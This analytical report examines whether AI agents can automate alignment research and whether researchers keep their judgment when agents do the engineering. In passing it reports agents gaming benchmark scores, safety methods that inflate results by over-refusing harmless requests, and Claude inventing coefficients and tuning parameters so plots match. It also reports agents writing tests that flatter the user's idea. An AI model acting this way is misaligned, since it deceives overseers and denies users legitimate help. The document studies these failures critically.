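### Problems with and without a clear score

How far these results extend depends on how many alignment problems have a usable score. Anthropic says that it chose weak-to-strong supervision because success there has a single objective measure, and that most alignment problems are less neat. For the August study, the team likewise chose failures that already had public benchmarks.

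*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) distinguishes between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, so experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The difficult ones are those that people systematically misjudge. The paper gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether.

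They argue that alignment research contains more fuzzy work than research on making models more capable. Researchers can directly measure whether a model has become better at mathematics, but they can't safely give an advanced model the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge, without a score to settle the question, how much the results reveal about the danger.

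A score that looks reasonable can still mislead an agent. In the 2023 sycophancy project, an agent optimizing only for the score on the opinion questions would have kept the training, even though it made the smallest model agree with every incorrect sum.

The August study has several similar problems. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the agents a single benchmark for prompt injection instead of several. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and nearly as much on a second, but it closed only 2% on a third and made the model worse on a fourth. When they ran a larger version of the experiment on jailbreaks, the gains barely transferred. They conclude that it's hard to predict which benchmarks will produce methods that work more widely, so agents should optimize for as many as possible.

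Larger experiments on ten failures at once showed another weakness. A model can look safe most easily by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. The team had expected this and rejected any method that made the model refuse too much. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring method reached 48% but failed this check, and the best method that passed every check reached 22%. Without the check, the agents would have appeared more than twice as successful, and the resulting model would have been less useful.

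A third check could rule out a collapse in the models' capabilities, but not a moderate loss. Anthropic says that the agents fixed all ten failures without degrading the models' capabilities. But the technical report shows that the models' ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The methods passed because the team had tested only 200 prompts, too few to distinguish a drop of that size from chance. Some agents in both studies also gamed the scoring instead of solving the problem.

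Producing more research on fuzzy problems can make matters worse. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when agents learn from human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people don't notice. More results also put pressure on reviewers to check each one quickly. And the results may all depend on the same assumption. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million if their errors are independent, but 30% if they all rest on one assumption that has a 30% chance of being false. Agents built on the same model are especially likely to share assumptions. These are arguments about future systems, and nobody has yet measured how often such errors get past human reviewers.

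Researchers may be able to turn fuzzy problems into crisp ones. Anthropic suggests that if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked in general, people could use it to train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as how well a research project is planned. The weak teacher would then be a person whose judgments are only partly reliable. Bowkis's group sees a difficulty with training on tasks that people can grade and hoping that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. Nobody can check whether it has without being able to grade the harder tasks. The agents' best methods did carry over to new benchmarks, but people could confirm that only because those benchmarks had answers.

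For now, people have to choose the problem and build the scoring, which takes both engineering skill and research judgment. Chen and colleagues kept the hidden test data under a separate user account that the agents couldn't read. They had to make every benchmark run in about half an hour, which sometimes meant substituting a different grader and checking that it agreed with the original. Deciding to check refusals separately required understanding how models can appear safe. Making the instruction-following check sensitive enough would have required more prompts, which would have slowed the evaluation of every method the agents submitted.

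## How good AI models are at research judgment

The automated alignment researchers could make up for weak research taste by trying many methods, but only after people had chosen the problem and built the scoring system. The second premise of the argument about engineering skill is that people still choose problems and interpret results better than agents do. Specialising in judgment is worthwhile only while that remains true.

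Researchers have mostly tested one part of judgment at a time, and models do much better on some parts than on others.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic compared its models with its own researchers using Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. Anthropic gave several Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

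Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 won 55% and 59%, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure could be off by almost nine points, so the differences between consecutive models could easily be chance, but the rise from 51% to 64% is probably real.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so a score of 51% doesn't mean the model is as good as the researcher. If a researcher and a model each picked a sound next step 80% of the time, and made their mistakes independently, the model would score 90% on this test despite being no better than the researcher. It would win the 80% of cases where it picked a sound step, and half of the 20% where both steps were poor. By that standard, even 64% is a long way from parity. Anthropic says the test isn't a like-for-like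 comparison and uses it mainly to compare models with one another.

Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, to check that the Claude judge didn't simply favour Claude. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of these cases. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, the judge would prefer its suggestions half the time overall only if detours made up about two-thirds of all moments (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% = 50%). Anthropic's researchers presumably go wrong much less often than that, so they are probably still better than the model on average.

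A model can be useful without being better on average, because a researcher can ask it for second opinions and ignore the bad ones. But the researcher has to recognise the good ones without knowing how the session will end, whereas the judge knew.

These are middle-level decisions. Somebody had already decided that the crash or the poor score was worth investigating.

### Predicting which method will work

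The part of taste that predicts which ideas will work is easier to test than most, because an experiment eventually gives the answer.

For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and recorded which method in each pair did better on most of the benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for looking up earlier papers. They then had it predict the better method in 1,585 pairs where at least one method was too recent to appear in its training data. It was right 77% of the time.

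The researchers also recruited 25 experts in natural language processing to judge 45 of the pairs. Five experts with a relevant background judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about as often as a coin toss, while the AI system was right 64.4% of the time. The human score rose to 60% when the researchers counted only the best expert on each topic, whom they picked after seeing the results.

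The system beat the majority by seven pairs and the best experts by two, but with so few pairs, the size of its lead is uncertain. The experts' score is harder to reconcile with the view that human taste is the scarce resource, because they were judging ideas in areas they knew and their experience helped them very little.

Models without this training also did poorly. GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before fine-tuning, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did about as well or slightly better. A score of 52% may still reflect some ability, because each model saw every pair of methods in both orders and got credit only if it chose the right one both times. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25%.

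*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used the same strict scoring and got similar results from a much smaller model. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 20% to 77.1% after training on pairs taken from public leaderboards. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without that training. On recent pairs from outside language processing, however, the trained model fell to 45.7% and GPT-5 to 46%. Much of what the small model had learned applied only to the field it had trained on.

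Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, and it got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The evidence that models can predict results is therefore strongest for published methods compared on established benchmarks, where models can learn from thousands of past results.

### Ideas before and after anyone tries them

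Comparing two existing research ideas is easier than coming up with a good one. In an earlier study, expert reviewers rated research ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, above ideas from human experts. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether that advantage lasted once people carried out the ideas.

They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea without revealing whether it came from a person (19 ideas) or the model (24 ideas). The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper about their experiments. Other experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average ratings out of ten.

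| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four ratings. They also ended lower on all four, but when each idea was counted once, the final difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model's ideas were worse than people's. It does show that they had looked better than they were.

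Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed weak effects, missing baselines and high computing costs. Some of the model's ideas were also impractical. In six projects, it had proposed recruiting people to rate outputs, but the researchers used automatic scoring to save time and money. Excluding those six projects did not change the conclusions.

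Si and colleagues studied only ideas for new ways of prompting language models, so a model might do better or worse on other kinds of research. They also found that ratings given before the experiments were mostly only weakly related to ratings given afterward. This is consistent with the experts' poor results in the prediction study, and it means that people often misjudge proposals before they are tested, whoever wrote them.

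Models may not be much help in screening research proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from conference submissions and compared models' verdicts with reviewers' soundness scores. The models were persistently too optimistic, so an agent that screened its own ideas would probably let through attractive but weak ones.

#### Newer models and a narrower range of ideas

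*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave six newer models the research literature up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI. It then compared the proposals with the papers people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as other human papers did.

Eleven reviewers also rated 96 proposals and 96 of the papers without knowing which were which. The proposals scored slightly lower than the papers on presentation (58 against 63 out of 100) and much lower on expected success (50 against 71). The comparison somewhat favours people, because researchers seldom publish ideas that failed. But the ratings point to the same weakness as the 2025 experiment. The proposals read well, but their ideas would probably not work as well as the published ones.

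Matching human papers is a doubtful measure of taste. The model whose ideas matched best, Llama 4 Scout, got the lowest quality ratings from the reviewers. Most of the six models were small or inexpensive, so the results may understate what the strongest models can do.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models are closer to people in what they work on than in how they approach it. In one area, models that were each given a topic covered nearly all the tasks and methods in the human papers, but only about half of the combinations. This is almost the opposite of the common view that models can do everything except choose the problem. However, it is much easier to work on the same problems as everyone else than to pick out the few that matter.

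Models also tend to repeat the same kind of idea. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models the earlier work that probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas aimed to connect separate pieces of earlier work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. The prompt may explain part of the difference, since instructing models to look for gaps across a handful of papers encourages them to connect those papers. A lab that relied on models for ideas might still get many variations on one kind of project.

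### Judging proposals for alignment research

These studies all concern AI research in general. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, and included newer models than Anthropic's next-step test did.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to study attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from one to five, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

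At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal in a pair, another shared the preference only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% among judgments that researchers still felt strongly about after the discussion. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores for these pairs favoured the same proposal 77% of the time.

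The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Nearly all the others did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models at agentic work. Each score could be off by about ten points, so the ranking is unreliable, but the gap between most of the models and the researchers is large.

Some of Fable 5's mistakes may be easy to fix. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues had told the models to give little weight to how well a proposal answered its question, but the models weighed this heavily anyway. When the team removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Fable 5 also scored higher when it thought for longer, from 48%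 at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest.

The benchmark measures agreement with researchers about proposals that nobody has carried out. The researchers were allotted about six minutes to score each proposal and four more to discuss it. If they share a mistaken view of what matters, a model with better judgment would score lower for disagreeing with them. This is a real possibility, since the language-processing experts did no better than chance when their judgments were checked against experimental results. Still, the result shows that current models can't yet replace the feedback a junior alignment researcher gets from experienced colleagues.

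### Training models on the field's own verdicts

Whether models can learn taste depends partly on having enough examples of it. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to find examples. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had received many more citations than the other, and trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts.

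Accuracy rose steadily with training data and model size. In one model family, it went from 61.9% with 1.5 billion parameters to 81.5% with 32 billion. The best trained model reached 82.7% and did as well on papers newer than its training data. It could also usually tell which of two conference submissions had received better reviews.

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% with no special training. Taste of this kind may come with general ability, although GPT-5.4 could also have remembered which of the older papers became famous. *TastyBench*, an early research update from December 2025, had reported that leading models were bad at predicting how quickly papers would gain citations. The pairs in *TastyBench* may have been harder, since Tong and colleagues used only pairs with a clear difference.

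Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to teach a second model to propose ideas. About 80% of the time, three other AI models preferred the second model's ideas to those it proposed before training. But nobody carried out these ideas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ideas had also looked good before they were carried out.

Citations show what other researchers found useful, which depends on fashion as well as importance. *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of research taste. A model trained on them learns the taste of a research community, including its mistakes. This is a serious limitation for alignment research, because a neglected problem has few papers and few people to cite them.

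### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set a deadline of September 2026 for an AI system that could work as a research intern, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. He set a second deadline of March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that by its own measurements it had met the first deadline.

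OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that people can direct to complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Meeting the goal is therefore better evidence that models can implement research with little human labor than that they have good judgment.

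Even on well-defined tasks, the agents needed help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't separate corrections to the code from changes of direction, so the figure can't show which skill the agents lacked.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because an agent could set a project's direction in one paragraph and then write thousands of lines of code.

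### Which parts of judgment researchers have tested

The second premise holds for some parts of research judgment but not others, and these studies don't test several of the most important parts.

| Part of judgment | Result | What counted as the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which of two methods works | Trained models did better than experts | Results of experiments |
| Choosing the next step | Researchers probably still better on average, but models improving | Verdict of a Claude model that knew how the session ended |
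| Producing ideas that hold up | A 2024 model's ideas lost more of their rating than people's | Expert reviews after the experiments |
| Recognising an unsound proposal | Models too optimistic | Conference reviewers' scores |
| Ranking alignment proposals | Best model 60%, researchers 77% | Researchers' preferences |
| Predicting a paper's influence | Best models right about 82% of the time | Citations |
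| Deciding which results to trust | Not tested directly | – |
| Deciding when to stop | Tested only indirectly, through detours | – |
| Choosing a problem that turns out to matter | Not tested | – |

Models do best at research judgments for which there are many past cases with known outcomes. Implementation was easy to automate for the same reason, since a program either passes its checks or fails them. An engineer who retrains to predict which method will score highest on a benchmark may therefore be moving to work that agents will soon do better. Judgments that nobody knows how to score are the least exposed to automation.

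### Whether models will learn to choose problems

In one of the two readings of the evidence that Anthropic describes, research taste is "just another AI capability" that models lack at first and later acquire, as they learned to explain jokes and solve riddles. The rise from 51% to 64% on the next-step test fits this reading, and so does the finding that larger models and more data improve citation predictions. Anthropic adds that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so a model might not need exceptional taste to do most of the work.

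On the second reading, more computing power and data may never produce some kinds of judgment. Anthropic acknowledges that this could be true of whatever separates a great researcher from a competent one. The main reason to think so is that researchers get no quick feedback on their choice of problem. Wen and colleagues could train on 6,000 pairs because conference papers record which method did better, but there is no comparable record of which alignment problems were worth years of work.

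Like models, people lack quick feedback on which problems will matter, so by Kahneman and Klein's standard their intuitions about this also deserve little trust. Slow feedback is a good reason to expect models to improve slowly at choosing problems, but it is no reason to think people are already good at it.

People may have other advantages over models. They know what their colleagues are working on and what the field neglects, much of which never appears in a paper. They can also argue with one another, which helped the safety researchers agree but may not have made them right. But models can read far more of the history of science than any person, and developers could give them access to researchers' conversations.

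A fair test would have people and models each choose a set of alignment problems, give both sets the same funding and agents, and compare the results several years later, but by then the models would be long out of date.

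## Whether hands-on engineering builds understanding of models

Agents can already run many experiments, but people still have to decide which problems to work on and which results to trust. Nearly everyone who does this well today learned it while building their own experiments. The third premise is that people can acquire and keep good judgment without practising implementation. If that is wrong, newcomers who leave all the building to agents so they can specialise in judgment may never develop good judgment.

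### The argument for learning by building

The opposing argument has four steps:

1. Judgment about experiments rests largely on intuition, and people develop sound intuition by making many predictions and finding out which were wrong.
2. Implementation supplies those occasions. Someone who builds an experiment expects something at every stage, such as that the training error will fall or that the model will answer in the right format, and usually learns within hours whether it happened.
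3. When an agent does the building, it also deals with the surprises, and the person sees only the final result.
4. People who stop implementing therefore stop learning, and their judgment eventually goes out of date.

The first step fits what Kahneman and Klein concluded about expert intuition. The second is harder to assess, because much of the work in a machine-learning experiment is small and irritating. Tools break, or a run crashes halfway because a number has grown too large for the computer to store. These chores tend to get harder as the research does, though researchers often expect to outgrow them. A beginner spends hours trying to install the software that runs the chips, and an experienced researcher spends as long on a training run that has stalled because two machines are waiting for each other. Original experiments bring more of this work, because existing tools don't fit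 them.

The astrophysicist Minas Karamanis argues in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026) that scientists learn through the hours they spend on chores such as debugging. He imagines two doctoral students who each publish a sound paper after a year. One did the work by hand, and the other had an agent summarise the reading, fix the code and write the paper. Their supervisor can't tell them apart, but only the first can look at a plot and suspect that something is wrong with it. Karamanis thinks nobody can tell in advance which chores will be instructive, since a person may realise only years later which afternoon of debugging taught them something.

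The story of the two students assumes its conclusion, but Karamanis also discusses a real case. The physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude through a theoretical calculation and had a publishable paper in two weeks instead of a year. Claude's first draft looked professional, but Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match and had invented coefficients. Schwartz noticed because he had done similar calculations by hand for decades. This is only one expert's experience, and someone who had only checked many such calculations might have caught the errors too.

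Other writers think researchers can separate the two kinds of work. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), an essay on social science, observes that every stage of a project includes some tasks that can be reduced to rules and others that need unwritten judgment, and it advises researchers to delegate the first kind and keep the second. The essay draws on a single system its author built and leaves testing this advice to future work. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) doubts that experimental work divides so neatly, because scientists make judgments as they go, such as whether an instrument is behaving normally or an anomaly deserves attention.

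How much a researcher can safely delegate may depend on the method. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) contrasts systematic reviews, where understanding comes mainly from combining studies rather than finding them, with ethnography, where the researcher's relationship with the people studied is the method. Alignment research has elements of both. Filling in templates for a dataset resembles searching for studies, while finding out when a model gives in, by talking to it for an afternoon, is closer to ethnography.

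Hands-on engineering could build intuition about models through writing the code, running many experiments, and reading what the models produce. The same person used to do all three. Agents remove the need to write the code, may greatly increase the number of experiments, and leave researchers to choose how much of the output they read.

### Writing the code

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers still learn a new tool when AI helps them use it. They recruited 52 people, mostly professional or freelance programmers, who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, such as writing a timer that kept counting while other functions ran. A randomly chosen half also had a chatbot that could see their code and write the whole solution on request.

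Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on reading code, finding bugs and the ideas behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out questions about writing code, partly because they expect that skill to matter less as AI does more of it. In two pilots, a quarter to a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so for the main trial the researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

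The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although all of its members finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. People could fix some of the extra errors only by understanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing them taught people to debug, which supports the second step of the argument. But they hadn't planned to compare types of question, so this result needs a separate test.

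They also watched recordings of how people in the AI group used the chatbot, and sorted them into six patterns.

| How the programmer used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
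| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had AI write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI debug or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers. But the two highest scorers let AI write their code, and people who retyped the chatbot's code learned no more than those who pasted it in. Thinking about the code seems to matter more than producing it. If so, the first source of intuition doesn't strictly depend on people writing code.

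#### Agents instead of chatbots

Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to reduce learning further, because agents leave people with less to do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with 54 computer science students, who had 50 minutes to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their files directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

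The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, with only a few extracts to look at. The agent group had built better games in less time but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. Knowing more about web programming helped students in both groups understand their code, but in the agent group it made no difference to the quality of the game, so a supervisor could not have told from the finished work who understood it.

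Next, both groups had 20 minutes to add features to their games without the agent, and they did about equally well. The agent group started from better code, which made up for their weaker understanding of it. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the starting code, the agent group did worse.

Reviewing the agent's work didn't fully make up for not writing the code. The seven students who approved its edits file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who at some point let edits through automatically. The careful reviewers also knew more about web programming at the start, yet they still scored below the average for students who wrote their own code. The six who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, about the same as those who pasted in the task description. Explanations may not always help, then, although the best results in Shen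 and Tamkin's trial might suggest that they do.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several trials with conflicting results. In one, by Contractor and Reyes, 211 people took a test without AI after some of them had used an assistant. Access to the assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were mainly among people who had asked for explanations. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI improved people's performance at first but later lowered their performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In all of these trials, participants chose how to use the AI.

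#### Learning less from each task but doing more of them

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but points out that people who work faster also do more tasks. If they learn 75% as much from each task, they need to do only a third more tasks to learn the same amount. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the average quiz score of programmers with AI was almost exactly 75% of the average for those without it, though a quiz score is only a rough measure of how much someone learned. The programmers who had AI write everything scored 39%, and by the same arithmetic they would need to do about 1.7 times as many tasks as those without AI.

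A gain of that size is plausible with current agents, but a programmer who never has to track down an error won't learn to do it by completing twice as many tasks. Goedecke himself suspects that nothing really replaces working through a codebase by hand. He also notes that the trial used GPT-4o, already an old model. A newer one would have made fewer mistakes, giving the AI group even less practice at debugging.

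Both coding trials tested people's knowledge of code after at most a couple of hours of work. Someone can understand the Python library Trio well without knowing why a language model gives sycophantic answers. The trials are therefore better evidence about whether people can tell that an experiment ran correctly than about whether they understand models.

Checking experiments also takes knowledge of the particular system that runs them. Goedecke's *You have to beat the models at something* claims that agents now seldom make simple logical errors. Their mistakes resemble those of a clever engineer who has just joined the company, such as rewriting something that already exists or guarding against a problem that can't occur. Only people who know the system well catch such mistakes, and a second agent tends to miss them because it also lacks that knowledge. In an alignment team, an agent might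 use an old version of a grading program that everyone else knows is faulty. People can pick up some of this knowledge by using a system and talking to colleagues, without writing much of its code.

In *Read Less, Steer More*, Edward Yang describes coaching junior programmers who found they had to read much more code when they used agents. He advised them to give the agent precise orders and treat it as a very fast typist, because people find code easier to read when they have already decided what it should do. He also told beginners to approve every edit for a while to learn how models behave. Yang thinks people learn things from writing, testing and deploying code that they can't easily work out by thinking, and that anyone who needs to type code to see where it should go should keep typing it, at least at first. This is consistent with the result on retyping, because copying a finished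 answer doesn't require deciding what the code should do.

### Running more experiments

In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah says research taste develops slowly because testing an idea often takes months. If agents cut that to days, researchers could learn from many more ideas. On this view, handing implementation to agents would improve researchers' judgment.

BlueDot trains people for AI safety work and runs research sprints that last about 30 hours. Its *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* tells newcomers to have agents write all of their code, because taste develops over many iterations and there isn't time to learn both engineering and research. It also tells them to check that the code does what they intended by asking the model for a summary, then asking questions until they are confident. The results for students who asked for explanations in Balepur's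 trial are a reason to doubt that this check is enough, but having agents write the code to save time is sensible for such a short project.

Established researchers have noticed the same change. Willison (2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who says he can now get a first answer to a research question with almost no human effort, using Claude Code and a few days of computing time. Previously he would put together something clumsy himself or ask a student to run a quick test. He now gets more practice at finding out which questions are worth pursuing, but students may get less unless someone gives them agents and questions of their own.

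People learn most from an experiment when the result differs from what they expected. The LessWrong post *outrunning your headlights*, by someone who works in bioinformatics, argues that agents make it easy to run experiments without first forming an expectation. When an analysis took days to build, people had to consider beforehand whether it made sense. Now an agent suggests a method they have never heard of, and they press Enter to see what happens. After several rounds, the author says, they can no longer tell whether a result should please or worry them. The post recommends forming a strong opinion before each run and expecting that opinion to be wrong.

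Agents make experiments easier to run, but researchers could lose the benefit if they predict too few of the results. For example, a researcher who builds everything by hand might run 50 experiments a year and predict the results of 40. With agents, the same researcher might run 400. Predicting one result in 20 would give them 20 predictions, half as many as before, while predicting one in five would give them 80, twice as many. Writing down a prediction takes only a minute or two, but nothing in the work forces researchers to do it.

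The results also need to be accurate. According to the same post, agents tend to write tests likely to favour the user's idea and to interpret the results generously. A commenter describes Claude proposing to write a paper about a technique that reduced the training error by 0.001. If feedback is biased in this way, more of it makes researchers more confident in their hunches without improving those hunches. Researchers therefore need to understand the experiment well enough to notice when a test could hardly have failed.

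No trial has yet compared researchers who learned from many agent-run experiments with researchers who learned from fewer experiments they built themselves. The argument for running more experiments still rests on ideas about how people learn, as does the argument for doing routine engineering work by hand.

### Reading what models write

*Intuition in AI* (Lathia, 2025) argues that people can develop a deep intuition about an AI system only by reading its inputs and outputs. Lathia says technical people often avoid this because it seems less rigorous than looking at test scores. But if a system passes 99% of its tests, the score doesn't show whether the failures are harmless or disastrous, or whether some of the passes are poor answers.

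Research on sycophancy supports him. Scores alone couldn't show why an agent's training data did better than Wei and colleagues' data, but anyone who read a few conversations from each dataset would notice that the users challenge the model in different ways.

Of the three sources, reading depends least on engineering skill. A researcher can ask an agent to collect all the responses in which the model changed its answer, and then read them. Agents can also build tools that make reading easier. In Anthropic's 2025 study of its own staff, the alignment and safety team was among the teams that used Claude Code most for building interfaces, often to visualise data.

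Researchers can also skip reading conversations, because tools such as Petri score and summarise them. When people wrote their own evaluation scripts, they usually saw some raw output, at least while debugging. Now they have to choose to look at it, as Chen's team did before including each test in its study.

A small random sample can easily miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves in 1% of its answers, someone who reads 20 of them has an 18% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.99²⁰). Researchers also need to choose which answers to read, which requires some suspicion of what might be wrong.

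### People who already direct agents

Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions seems to be the best evidence that people can direct technical work without knowing how to program. Users whom a model rated as knowing their task well succeeded much more often than novices, while having a software job made little difference. Anthropic controlled for each session's type, estimated value, subject and month, and for whether the user had a software job, so the link with expertise isn't simply due to experts choosing easier work. In sessions that produced code, the ten largest occupational groups all had success rates within seven percentage points of software workers' rate, and managers did slightly better than software workers. Anthropic suspects this is partly because managers are more likely to tell Claude when they have what they wanted.

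Expertise mattered most when something went wrong. In sessions with clear evidence of trouble, such as failed tests, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. In alignment research, knowing what to do when an experiment fails would be a large part of research judgment.

The study supports the third premise less than it seems to, because it rated users' expertise separately for each task. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. In work on a codebase, a user could earn a high rating by knowing that codebase, so the expertise that predicted success in such work was partly engineering skill. Many tasks in an alignment project are similar, including working out why a training run gives strange results.

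Most of the benefit in the study came from moving beyond the novice level, and experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. If the same is true of research, people may need a working knowledge of how experiments fail, but not years of full-time implementation.

Anthropic's 2025 survey and interviews cover people closer to alignment research. Respondents kept most design decisions for themselves, but 55% used Claude every day for debugging, the skill on which Shen and Tamkin's AI group fell furthest behind. Some said they were losing the incidental learning that comes from solving a hard problem by hand. Because Claude takes them straight to the problem, they no longer read the irrelevant documents and code from which they would have learned how the system works.

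Several participants worried about what the study calls the "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skill to supervise Claude but may lose that skill by relying on it. One worried less about losing the ability to work alone than about losing the ability to use AI safely. A senior engineer mostly used Claude when they already knew what the answer should look like, and said they had learned to recognise it by doing software engineering "the hard way".

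Others disagreed. One engineer said that testing ideas more quickly had sped up their learning. Another admitted that their skills were fading, but said they no longer needed them and thought they could get them back. A third questioned whether "getting rusty" matters, since the worry assumes that people will go back to coding as they did before. That may be right about writing code, but it doesn't address the concern about supervision, which arises only if agents keep doing the work.

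In the interviews, some senior staff also said that junior colleagues asked them fewer questions because they asked Claude instead. Nanda and Olah both recommend learning research taste from a mentor's reactions, and a junior researcher who takes every small question to an agent has fewer chances to see those reactions.

These are opinions, and the sample was not random. About half of the respondents answered a general invitation on internal message channels, and the rest came from 207 people the researchers contacted directly. The answers weren't anonymous, which may have discouraged criticism of the company's product. The staff were using models that are now more than a year old. Employees who delegate more today may have lost more practice or found that they didn't need it.

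### Acquiring judgment and keeping it

People who learned to build experiments before agents existed are in a different position from those starting now. Karamanis says that his colleagues get good results from agents because they "came to the tools after the training". Without AI they would be slower, but they would still know what to do. They might still lose that judgment by relying on agents, but the trials can't show whether this happens, because they lasted only an hour or two and taught people something new.

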